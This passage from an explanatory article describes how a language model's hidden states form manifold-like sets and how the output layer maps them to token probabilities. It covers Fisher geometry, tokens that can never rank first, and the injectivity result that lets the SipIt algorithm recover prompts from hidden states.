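# Language Model Hidden States as Points on a Manifold, with the Output Distribution as Their Projection

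## From a prompt to a hidden state to next-token probabilities

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. It computes these probabilities using vectors, which are lists of numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space with 4,096 axes, so researchers can ask how far apart the vectors inside a model lie and what shape they form together. In a common picture, these internal vectors, or hidden states, lie on a curved surface, or manifold, and the model's output is a projection of the hidden state. The surface's shape depends on the inputs and the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

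### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most large language models use an architecture called the transformer. A program called a tokeniser first splits the prompt's characters into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token has an ID number in a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-3. As *Curved Inference* (2025) describes, the model uses this ID to look up one row in a learned table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers. At this stage the word "bank" has the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or money. Some models also add a vector that marks the token's position in the prompt, while others include position later.

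The layers supply the context. Each layer holds two blocks, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write their effect on the vector x at one position as two additions:

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at all earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The attention block computes a weight for the current position and for every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by learned matrices, takes their weighted sum and adds the result to x, the current position's vector. This lets the vector for "bank" pick up information from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The feedforward block uses only the current position's vector. It multiplies that vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and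 adds the result to x.

Each block adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum, which starts as the embedding, the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. The final vector at each position is therefore the embedding plus 64 additions, two per layer. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. If the embeddings count as layer 0, a ten-token prompt produces 330 hidden states in Gaperon.

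Each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, so the hidden state at the fifth token cannot depend on the sixth. Only the state at the last position can depend on the whole prompt, and the model uses that state to predict the next token.

### From the final hidden state to probabilities

After the top layer, the vector at the last position goes through three more steps, which *VISIT* (2023) describes for models like GPT-2. The first is normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. Llama 2 and many later models use a simpler version that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The normalised vector is the final hidden state, h.

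The model then scores each token in the vocabulary using the unembedding matrix, W, which has one row of d numbers per token. It multiplies each number in h by the matching number in the token's row and adds up the products to get the token's score, called its logit. The logit is large when h is long and points the same way as the row, and negative when the two point in opposing directions. Some models add a constant to each logit, and some reuse the embedding matrix as W to save memory.

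Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a last function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Each result lies between 0 and 1 and they add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the vocabulary (*Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures*, 2024).

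In an example small enough to work by hand, a model has hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. The example omits the normalisation, and the prompt produces the state h = (2, 1). The rows of W are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, −1) for C.

| Token | Row of W | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 | 7.389 | 0.73 |
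| B | (0, 1) | 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 | 2.718 | 0.27 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −2 − 1 = −3 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The exponentials sum to 10.157, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. A's logit is one higher than B's, so A is about 2.7 times as probable. C's row points almost directly away from h, so its probability is close to zero. If a different prompt had led to h = (1, 2), A and B would have swapped probabilities.

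After the model computes the probabilities, a separate procedure picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution. It appends the token to the prompt, and the whole computation runs again. Only the draw is random. The same prompt and weights give the same hidden states and probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between runs on different hardware.

### Manifolds and their dimension

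A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension when seen closely enough. The surfaces of the Earth and of a doughnut are two-dimensional manifolds, because any small patch of either looks like a plane. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, since any short piece of it looks like a straight line. A figure eight is not a manifold, because its crossing is an X at any magnification. A balloon on a string is not one either, because the balloon's skin is two-dimensional and the string, if thin enough, is one-dimensional. A smooth manifold also has no corners or creases.

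Any such description involves two kinds of dimension. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in the surrounding space, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move along the manifold. A sheet of paper in a room has an ambient dimension of three and an intrinsic dimension of two, even when it is rolled into a tube. *Manifold Learning Intro* (Meilă, 2022) gives an example closer to the case of language models, a set of 698 grey photographs of faces, each 64 by 64 pixels. Each photograph is a list of 4,096 brightness values, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the same number as in many models' hidden states. But across the set the head only turns left or right and up or down, so the photographs lie on a two-dimensional surface.

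Because that surface is curved, its effective rank, the number of straight directions that account for the spread of its points, can be large even when its intrinsic dimension is small. A coiled spring made of thin wire, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but spreads along three straight directions. A report that hidden states are "low-dimensional" may refer to either quantity.

Mabrok (2026) makes the common picture explicit in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*. In this view, all the hidden states a model can produce at a given layer lie on a smooth manifold whose intrinsic dimension is far lower than that of the surrounding space, and the model generates language by projecting points on that manifold onto the vocabulary.

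### Which set of states?

With the prompt and weights fixed, the hidden state at a given layer and position is a single vector, which is a point and has no shape. A manifold therefore requires a set of many states, and its shape depends on what varies between them. At least four kinds of set appear in the literature, often under the same name.

The last-token cloud is the closest to Mabrok's definition. It consists of the hidden states at the last position of many prompts, all taken from the same layer. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) sampled 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text and computed these clouds for every layer of five models. They chose the last token because it is the only one that carries information about the whole sequence and the only one used to predict what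 comes next. The points in such a cloud differ because the texts differ in subject, grammar and other ways.

A prompt cloud holds the states of all the tokens of one prompt at one layer. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) cut each of 2,244 prompts to 1,024 tokens, which gave them 2,244 clouds per layer, each with 1,024 points. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the state at the hundredth token is the last-token state of a prompt that stops there. A prompt cloud is therefore a last-token cloud over 1,024 prompts that each extend the one before, but its points share nearly all their text, unlike those of other last-token clouds.

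The choice between last-token states from many texts and token states within one prompt can reverse a result. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of their texts, which keeps the same words but destroys grammar and sense, the intrinsic dimension of the last-token clouds fell in the middle layers. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each prompt, the dimension of the prompt clouds rose. They attribute the disagreement to which states each cloud contains, since states from unrelated texts have little meaning in common, while states within one coherent text are strongly correlated until shuffling breaks up the correlations. Neither group made an error, but the claim that shuffled text has lower-dimensional hidden states holds only for the last-token clouds, so it is unclear unless it specifies the set of states.

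A concept manifold is a much smaller object, traced by the hidden state as the experimenter varies one thing, such as the day of the week. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the states of all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, of which there are seven for weekdays. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) studies quantities that vary continuously, including temperature and hue, but its interventions also rely on averages: it sorts the states into five to ten bins and joins the averages of neighbouring bins with straight segments. In both papers, the experimenters construct the curve between the averages. Any seven points span at most six dimensions, and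 a smooth loop can pass through them in any order, so the informative questions are whether their order follows the calendar and whether a position halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents anything in the model. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests the second question with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times and all seven days, to see whether the time of day moves a state from one weekday towards the next.

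Finally, if we hold the prompt and the position fixed and vary the layer, the state moves from the token's embedding to the vector that the model uses for prediction. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls this the vertical trajectory. The paper also defines a horizontal trajectory, which stays at one layer and follows the newest token as the model writes, visiting the points of a prompt cloud in order. The vertical trajectory is a series of separate points, not a continuous curve. In a 32-layer model it has 33 points, and each layer uses its own weights to move the state from one point to the next.

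Studies of these paths usually combine many of them. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) takes every position in a text where a given token, such as "dog", comes next and averages the states at each layer. In a 12-layer model this gives 13 averages, from the mean embedding of the words before "dog" to the mean vector from which the model predicts it. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) follows last-token states through the layers and reports that their movement is low-dimensional, though it notes that its simple test sequences may be part of the reason. Such a finding is only meaningful across many paths, because a single path of 33 points spans at most 32 of 4,096 directions and would look low-dimensional even if the layers moved the state at random. The shape of the paths also does not establish the shape of the clouds, because each point on a path belongs to a different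 layer and therefore to a different cloud.

### Finitely many points

All of these sets are finite, whereas the word "manifold" suggests a continuous space. A model has a limited vocabulary and a maximum input length, called its context window, so it can receive only finitely many different prompts. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) trained a toy model with a vocabulary of 0 and 1 and a context window of three tokens. It can receive 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different inputs, so it has at most 14 final hidden states.

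For a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, there are roughly Tᴷ possible inputs. GPT-3's window is 2,048 tokens, which gives about 10⁹⁶²⁸ inputs. (Zekri and colleagues report 10⁹⁶³², which counts the possible steps from one input to the next.) Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful ones by replacing T, for every token after the first, with the much smaller number of tokens that can sensibly follow. Both numbers are finite, but too large for the inputs to be listed. Mabrok's definition allows sequences of every length, so its set of states is infinite. Those states could still be numbered one by one, so there are fewer of them than there are points on a surface.

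Each point in a finite set has a neighborhood that contains no other point in the set, so a finite set of hidden states is, strictly speaking, a manifold of dimension zero. *Manifold Learning* (2014), a set of notes on the statistics of such data, classifies this case as clustering. *Efficient Sampling with Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the notion of a manifold as not well defined for discrete data such as text. It instead assumes a continuous set of hidden causes and a continuous function from causes to data, and requires the data to lie close to the surface formed by the function's outputs.

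Most authors treat the smooth surface as an idealisation and claim that the actual states lie near it. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) defines "near" by requiring a manifold of dimension r, much smaller than the ambient dimension d, such that all but a small fraction δ of the states that arise in normal use lie within a small distance ε of it. Because the definition covers only normal use, a state that arises only from a random string of tokens can lie anywhere without contradicting the claim.

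Any finite set of hidden states lies on a one-dimensional manifold, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if there is no limit on how much it twists. Claiming that a model's hidden states lie on a manifold is therefore informative only if the claim also limits how sharply the manifold bends. According to Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, many AI papers tacitly include such a limit by assuming that data concentrate near a manifold of low curvature. They also warn that standard manifold-fitting software returns a smooth surface for any data, even when the best surface is so contorted that a manifold describes the data poorly.

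Prompts produce only separate points, but one reason to keep the surface in the description is that the space between those points can be tested. Attention, feedforward blocks, W and softmax accept any vector of the right length, so an experimenter can overwrite a hidden state with a vector that no prompt produces and run the rest of the computation. A proposed surface predicts which in-between vectors the model will process like ordinary hidden states, and experiments can show that prediction to be wrong.

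Two questions remain. The first is whether a given set of states, at a given layer, lies close to a smooth surface of low dimension and moderate curvature. The second is whether the output is a projection of the state, and the answer depends on what "projection" means. In ordinary speech, a projection loses information, as a shadow loses an object's depth. Ferrando and colleagues use the word for multiplication by the unembedding matrix, which turns 4,096 numbers into a longer list, one per token. Mabrok uses it for the step from a hidden state to a single chosen token, which maps a great many states to each token. The two questions are independent, because information could be lost from states scattered through all 4,096 dimensions and fully preserved from states on a perfect circle.

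## What the output layer keeps and discards from a hidden state

In linear algebra, a projection is a linear map from a space to itself that gives the same result whether applied once or twice. For example, setting every point's height to zero projects a room onto its floor, and doing it again changes nothing. The unembedding matrix W is not a projection in this sense. In Llama 3.1 8B, it maps 4,096 numbers to 128,256, so it cannot act on its own output. If every direction of change in the state affects at least one logit, W also gives different logits to any two different states. The possible logits then form a stretched and tilted copy of the 4,096-dimensional state space inside the much larger logit space. This limits which logits the model can produce but preserves every dimension of the state.

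The softmax need not lose any information about the hidden state either. In the three-token example, where A, B and C have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), we can recover the hidden state from the probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. This difference is 1 for A and B, so h₁ − h₂ = 1, and 5 for A and C, so 2h₁ + h₂ = 5. The only solution is h = (2, 1), the original state.

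In models like GPT-2, the final normalisation subtracts the mean from the hidden state. This step is a strict projection, since doing it twice gives the same result as doing it once, and it removes one dimension out of hundreds. Authors rarely mean this step when they write "projection". In the uses described earlier, Ferrando and colleagues mean multiplication by W, which can preserve everything in the hidden state, while Mabrok means choosing the most probable token, which preserves almost nothing.

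### Where information disappears

The losses occur before and after W. Before it, the normalisation divides the vector by its own size, so a vector and the same vector ten times as long produce almost the same final hidden state. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the normalised vectors, before the learned rescaling, as lying on a sphere, whose radius is 64 if the vector has 4,096 numbers. A trace of the length survives because models add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves shorter vectors very slightly inside the sphere.

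A hidden state's length can still affect the output indirectly. Suppose the states in the example have a third coordinate that W maps to zero, and that the normalisation scales every vector to length √5, the length of (2, 1). It then leaves (2, 1, 0) unchanged. If the last layer adds 3.87 to the third coordinate, the vector becomes twice as long, so the normalisation halves every coordinate and the first two become (1, 0.5). The logits also halve, which lowers A's probability from 0.73 to 0.59 but keeps the tokens in the same order.

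*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that real models use this mechanism. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 directions, the singular values of W drop sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th. Certain neurons in the last feedforward block, called entropy neurons, write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions after the drop. The researchers fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's prediction error, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its scale frozen. The two measurements agreed for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, only a small fraction of the effect remained once the scale was frozen. The researchers also found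 entropy neurons in Llama 2 7B and several other models. Entropy neurons change how confident the model is, mostly without changing its top choice.

After W produces the logits, the softmax discards any constant added to all of them, so the logits (2, 1, −3) and (102, 101, 97) give identical probabilities. It discards nothing else, since subtracting the mean from the log-probabilities recovers the logits minus their own mean. This step loses information about the hidden state only if moving the state in some direction would raise every logit equally, and the example has no such direction.

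Picking a token discards far more of the hidden state than the output layer does. A choice among Llama 3.1's 128,256 tokens carries at most 17 bits of information, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. This loss doesn't hinder the model, because it can recompute the state from the text and its weights, but someone who sees only the chosen token can't.

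### How much a small move changes the output

Two states can have different output distributions and still be almost impossible to tell apart by their outputs. To measure this, we need to know how much a small move of h changes the probabilities. For a token t with vector wₜ, its row of W,

log pₜ = wₜ · h − log Σ exp(wₛ · h)

where the sum runs over all tokens s. The derivative with respect to h is wₜ − w̄, where w̄ is the average of all the token vectors, each weighted by its current probability. A small step δ therefore changes log pₜ by (wₜ − w̄) · δ. Tokens whose vectors lie further along δ than the average gain probability, and the others lose it. If we square these changes and average them, again weighting by probability, we get δᵀG(h)δ, with

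G(h) = Σ pₜ (wₜ − w̄)(wₜ − w̄)ᵀ = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. G is the Fisher metric, which is the covariance matrix of the token vectors when we draw tokens from the model's output distribution.

G also approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output distributions p and p′ before and after a small step δ. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, computed as the average of log(p/p′) over tokens drawn from p. Let A be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The KL divergence equals the new value of A minus the linear approximation of that value from the old state. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) builds its geometry of hidden states on this identity. The first derivative of A with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities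 p, and the second derivative is diag(p) − ppᵀ, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves. The linear approximation already includes the first derivative, so for small steps the KL divergence is approximately the second-order term, ½ δᵀGδ.

The approximation works well in real networks. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) made small changes to hidden states a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through 11 models, and predicted the resulting KL divergence by carrying the metric back through the layers above. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22.

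In the three-token example at h = (2, 1), G has the rows (0.210, −0.185) and (−0.185, 0.204). For a step of length 1, δᵀGδ is 0.392 along (1, −1), about 18 times its value of 0.022 along (1, 1). Moving along (1, −1) shifts probability between A and B, which together hold 99.5% of it. Moving along (1, 1) raises the logits of A and B equally, so they gain probability only from C, which holds just 0.5%. Adding (0.5, −0.5) to h raises the probability of A from 0.73 to 0.88, whereas adding (0.5, 0.5) leaves A at 0.73 and lowers C from 0.005 to 0.001.

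### Nearly invisible directions

If the state continues along (1, 1) from (2, 1) to (12, 11), it travels a distance of 14, but A's probability changes by less than half a percentage point. States spread along this line would form a one-dimensional manifold, but their outputs would look like a single point. Output distributions can therefore appear to have fewer dimensions than the states that produced them, even though no dimension is strictly missing.

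A direction that barely affects the output at one state may affect it a great deal at another, so we cannot delete such directions and keep one smaller space for all states. At h = (0, 0), where all three tokens are equally likely, a small step along (1, 1) has three times the squared effect of one along (1, −1). At (2, 1), the step along (1, −1) has the larger effect. When a model is almost certain of the next token, the covariance is close to zero and small steps in any direction have little effect. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) similarly separates directions at earlier layers into those that affect the output and approximately "prediction-null" ones, and this split also holds only locally, around a given state.

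How much W stretches a direction is a poor guide to how much that direction affects the output distribution. In the example, a unit step along (1, 1) produces a logit change with three times the squared length of that from a unit step along (1, −1), but starting from (2, 1), it changes the probabilities far less. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found the same mismatch in ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu took the 5% of directions that W stretches least and replaced each state's component along them with the average over other texts. Compared with random changes of the same length, this moved the logits less but changed the output distribution several times as much. The most probable token changed in 25 to 48% of texts, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes.

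Xu's explanation is that most logits in a large vocabulary belong to implausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", the small difference between "cup" and "glass" matters most, and the vectors of such leading candidates differ disproportionately along the directions that W stretches least. But in the median text, the replacement raised the prediction error barely more than a random change did, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the average difference between the two.

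Xu and Stolfo and colleagues mostly studied different directions, which helps explain why their findings seem to contradict each other. Stolfo and colleagues found that the least-stretched directions barely reach the logits. GPT-2 Small has a dozen directions with almost no stretch, while the typical direction in Xu's bottom 5% is stretched more than half as much as the average over all directions. Xu also held the scale of the normalisation fixed, which rules out the indirect route that entropy neurons use. A few directions in Xu's models are almost invisible to the output. Qwen3-8B has two, because the learned multipliers in its final normalisation are almost zero there. Before those multipliers act, the two directions hold 43% of the squared length of the component that Xu replaced, so the vector varies a lot in directions that barely affect the output.

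Most directions are only partly visible in the output. Picozzi rescaled the coordinates so that W stretches every direction equally, then ranked the directions by their effect on the output. The squared effect fell roughly as one over the rank, at least from the 2nd to the 80th, so the 40th direction has about a twentieth of the squared effect of the 2nd. The decline is steady, with no obvious cutoff, so any count of the dimensions that matter to the output depends on how small an effect one ignores.

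Picozzi also points out that the outputs do not determine ordinary distances between hidden states. If we multiply every final hidden state by an invertible matrix M and replace W with WM⁻¹, all the outputs stay the same, but lengths and angles between states can change. A smooth surface stays smooth and keeps its dimension, but its curvature can change, so whether the surface is gently curved depends on a choice of coordinates that the outputs do not determine.

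### The region where each token ranks first

Mabrok's "projection" assigns a hidden state h to token t when t has a higher logit than every other token. Token t has a higher logit than token s when (wₜ − wₛ) · h > bₛ − bₜ, where bₜ and bₛ are biases, constants that some models add to the logits. The states that meet this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The region where t ranks first is the overlap of these half-spaces, one for each other token, so it is convex and has flat faces.

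The three-token example has no biases, and its regions are three wedges that meet at the origin. The wedges for A and B are each 108° wide, and the wedge for C is 143° wide. C's wedge is wider partly because of the length of its vector. A vector of length 1 in the same direction would have a wedge only 135° wide.

Mabrok describes the regions as a Voronoi diagram, which assigns each point to the nearest of a set of centres. Whether this is right depends on the following identity:

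wₜ · h = ½(|h|² + |wₜ|² − |h − wₜ|²)

The term |h|² is the same for every token, so it cannot affect the ranking. The top token is therefore the one with the smallest value of |h − wₜ|² − (|wₜ|² + 2bₜ). If all token vectors have the same length and there are no biases, the term in parentheses is also the same for every token. The token whose vector is nearest to h then ranks first, and the regions where each token ranks first form a Voronoi diagram. Otherwise, the regions form a power diagram, a weighted version of the Voronoi diagram. For example, at h = (0, −0.2), the nearest of the three token vectors is A's, but C ranks first. Mabrok states the equal-length condition when deriving the nearest-vector rule, but omits it when defining the regions.

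Biases could cancel the differences in length between the vectors. A theorem in *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams* (2022) shows that if each bias equals minus a quarter of the squared length of its vector, the regions form an ordinary Voronoi diagram whose centres are the vectors halved. Language model training isn't designed to produce this match. Only the differences between biases matter, because adding the same amount to all of them moves no boundary, as *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) notes.

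Near a boundary the top two logits are almost equal. Mabrok proves that, on a smooth manifold with well-behaved boundaries, the share of states whose top two logits differ by less than a small ε grows in proportion to ε, and reports roughly this growth in six models. This growth is weak evidence for a manifold, because states spread smoothly through the whole space would show it too. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) divides the states more finely, into regions that share the most likely next two tokens, then three, and so on. The regions shrink exponentially with the number of tokens, until some are too small for the model to reach.

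### Tokens that can never rank first

An ordinary Voronoi diagram gives every centre a region, but a power diagram can leave a centre with none. Suppose we add a fourth token, D, with the vector (0.2, 0.1). This point lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, so it is a weighted average of their vectors:

(0.2, 0.1) = 13/30 × (1, 0) + 10/30 × (0, 1) + 7/30 × (−1, −1)

Multiplying both sides by h shows that D's logit is the same weighted average of the other three logits for every h. An average cannot exceed the largest of its numbers, so D never ranks first. At h = (2, 1), D's logit is 0.5, behind A's 2 and B's 1. D's highest possible probability is about 26%, at a state where A has 32%. The model can still produce D if it samples the next token at random, but not if it always takes the most probable one.

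The argument works in any number of dimensions if the triangle is replaced by the convex hull of the other token vectors, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. A token whose vector is inside this hull can never rank first. If all token vectors have the same length, they lie on a sphere, where no point is inside the hull of the others, so every token can rank first for some hidden state.

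If we add a bias of 1 to D's logit, D ranks first in a triangle around the origin, where the other logits are small. But the farthest corner of that triangle, (1, −2), is √5 from the origin, so if the normalisation gave every state the length √5, as in the earlier example, D could at best tie for first place.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) introduced language-model researchers to the problem in *Stolen Probability*. The mathematics goes back at least to a 1967 paper by Thomas Cover on the orderings that linear functions can produce. The 2020 study used small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, with word vectors of 50 to 200 dimensions. An exact search for the hull was too slow, so the researchers used an approximate test to identify words inside it. In one network with 100 dimensions, they took the 500 words inside the hull and the 500 outside it that reached the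 highest probabilities in the training text. The inside words peaked at 8.6% on average and the outside words at 93%. With 200 dimensions, the figure for the inside words rose to 40%, which suggests that the effect weakens as vectors gain dimensions. The study does not show how common such words are, because the researchers tuned the test until it flagged at least 1,000 of them. They also argued that biases do not remove the effect. The biases in their networks were small, but, as D shows, the strict theorem does not hold with biases of any size.

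In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) checked 150 public models for tokens that no hidden state can rank first, using an exact method that accounts for biases. For each token, a fast search looks for a state that ranks it first. If the search fails, a linear program either finds such a state or proves that none exists within a generous range of values. None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had such tokens. Of the 143 translation models, 13 did, and nearly all of the tokens were stray characters or other tokeniser artefacts. Such tokens are probably rare mainly because the token vectors have many dimensions. With 10,000 random token vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect none once the vectors have more than about 30 dimensions.

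*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more transformer language models and found no such tokens in either. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) adds that outsiders could run the check on a model with secret weights, using only its outputs.

The full ranking of tokens is more restricted than the choice of which token ranks first. With two-dimensional states, three tokens can appear in all six possible orders, but the four tokens A, B, C and D can appear in only 12 of 24. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) shows a similar limit for classifiers that can assign several labels to one input. When the state has far fewer dimensions than there are labels, the classifier can produce only a small subset of the possible label combinations.

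## Whether different prompts can reach the same hidden state

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never reach the same hidden state, even though some steps in the model seem able to merge them. Attention averages many vectors into one, and normalisation maps a vector and its multiples to almost the same point. The theorem shows that the map from prompts to hidden states is almost always injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. It applies to the vector at the last position after the top layer, just before the final normalisation, for all prompts up to a fixed length. If training starts from random weights and takes any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the weights to reduce the prediction error, then with probability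 1 every prompt gives a different vector.

### Why collisions are exceptional

The proof fixes two prompts and varies the weights θ. Let D(θ) be the squared distance between the two last-token states, so the prompts collide when D(θ) = 0.

D is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, and so are their sums, products, compositions and quotients, provided the divisor is never zero. A transformer is built from such functions, as long as the nonlinear function in its feedforward blocks is analytic. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B use analytic functions there. An older choice, max(0, x), is not analytic, because it is zero for every negative x but not for positive x.

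If an analytic function is zero throughout some small region, it is zero everywhere. Otherwise, its zeros form a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume. For example, with two weights, a and b, and D = (a² − b)², the collisions lie on the parabola b = a², which has no area. Weights drawn at random from a bell curve land on it with probability 0.

To show that D is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last states. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, Nikolaou and colleagues set all the weights in the layers to zero. Every block then adds nothing, so the last state is the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and they choose these so that the sum differs between the two prompts. If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, they differ somewhere earlier. A single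 attention computation can then make the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy information about the token there. These weights need not resemble those of a useful model. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the collision sets of all pairs together still have measure zero.

Training could undo this only by compressing part of the distribution of weights into the collision set. One gradient descent step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the prediction error and η is the step size. The derivative of this step is I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and its determinant measures how much the step changes volume. The determinant is also analytic, so if it is nonzero for one setting of the weights, it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. When all weights are zero, it equals (1 − η²c²)ᵈ, where d is the number of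 coordinates in a state and c is the distance between the uniform distribution over tokens and the target distribution. Since c is below 1, this value is positive for any η between 0 and 1. A step therefore cannot compress a set of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to other smooth training methods, such as the widely used Adam. The extension does not cover clipping (capping the size of updates) or low-precision updates, both common in practice.

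### An exception for repeated tokens

The proof assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Llama, Mistral and many other models instead use rotary position embeddings, which leave the token embeddings unchanged and affect only the attention weights. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) proves that if a prompt consists of one token repeated, a model with rotary embeddings has the same hidden state at every position of a given layer. All positions start with the same vector. Attention takes a weighted average of these identical vectors, so the weights don't affect the result. The feedforward block then applies the same function at every position, so the next layer also starts with identical vectors.

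In a rotary model, a prompt of one "the" and a prompt of three have the same last-token state whatever the weights, so the theorem cannot hold for all prompts. Von Strauss's version allows for this case. It says that at each layer, either some pair of prompts has the same state for all weights, or almost all weights give every pair different states. Many models put a special start token before the prompt, which breaks the repetition. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) links rotary embeddings to models' difficulty in distinguishing a first token from its repeats.

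### Searching trained models for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. No distance fell below their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the final layer. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

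A second search started from the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives about 34 billion pairs of extended prompts for each original prompt, and no pair had the same state. A third test used 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, each followed by "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" every time, yet the top-layer states in Mistral 7B were all at least 3.49 apart.

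The billions of comparisons are limited evidence that different prompts never reach the same hidden state. A hundred thousand points scattered at random through thousands of dimensions would also stay more than 10⁻⁶ apart, and a random sample of text would miss rare collisions like those between repeated tokens. The tests do rule out the possibility that many ordinary prompts share a state.

### Recovering the text

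If each hidden state comes from only one prompt, it should be possible to recover the text from hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, does this given the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one produces the observed state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

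SipIt needs at most about a million checks to recover a 20-token prompt drawn from GPT-2's vocabulary, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including ten made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SipIt also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position.

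SipIt solves a much easier problem than the theorem describes. At each position it only has to distinguish the possible next tokens after a known text, whereas someone with just the last state would have to distinguish all possible prompts. The theorem implies that the last state is enough in principle to recover the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues give no efficient way to do so. Their warning that storing hidden states is in effect storing the user's text is therefore best supported when the states at all positions are available.

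### From hidden states to output distributions

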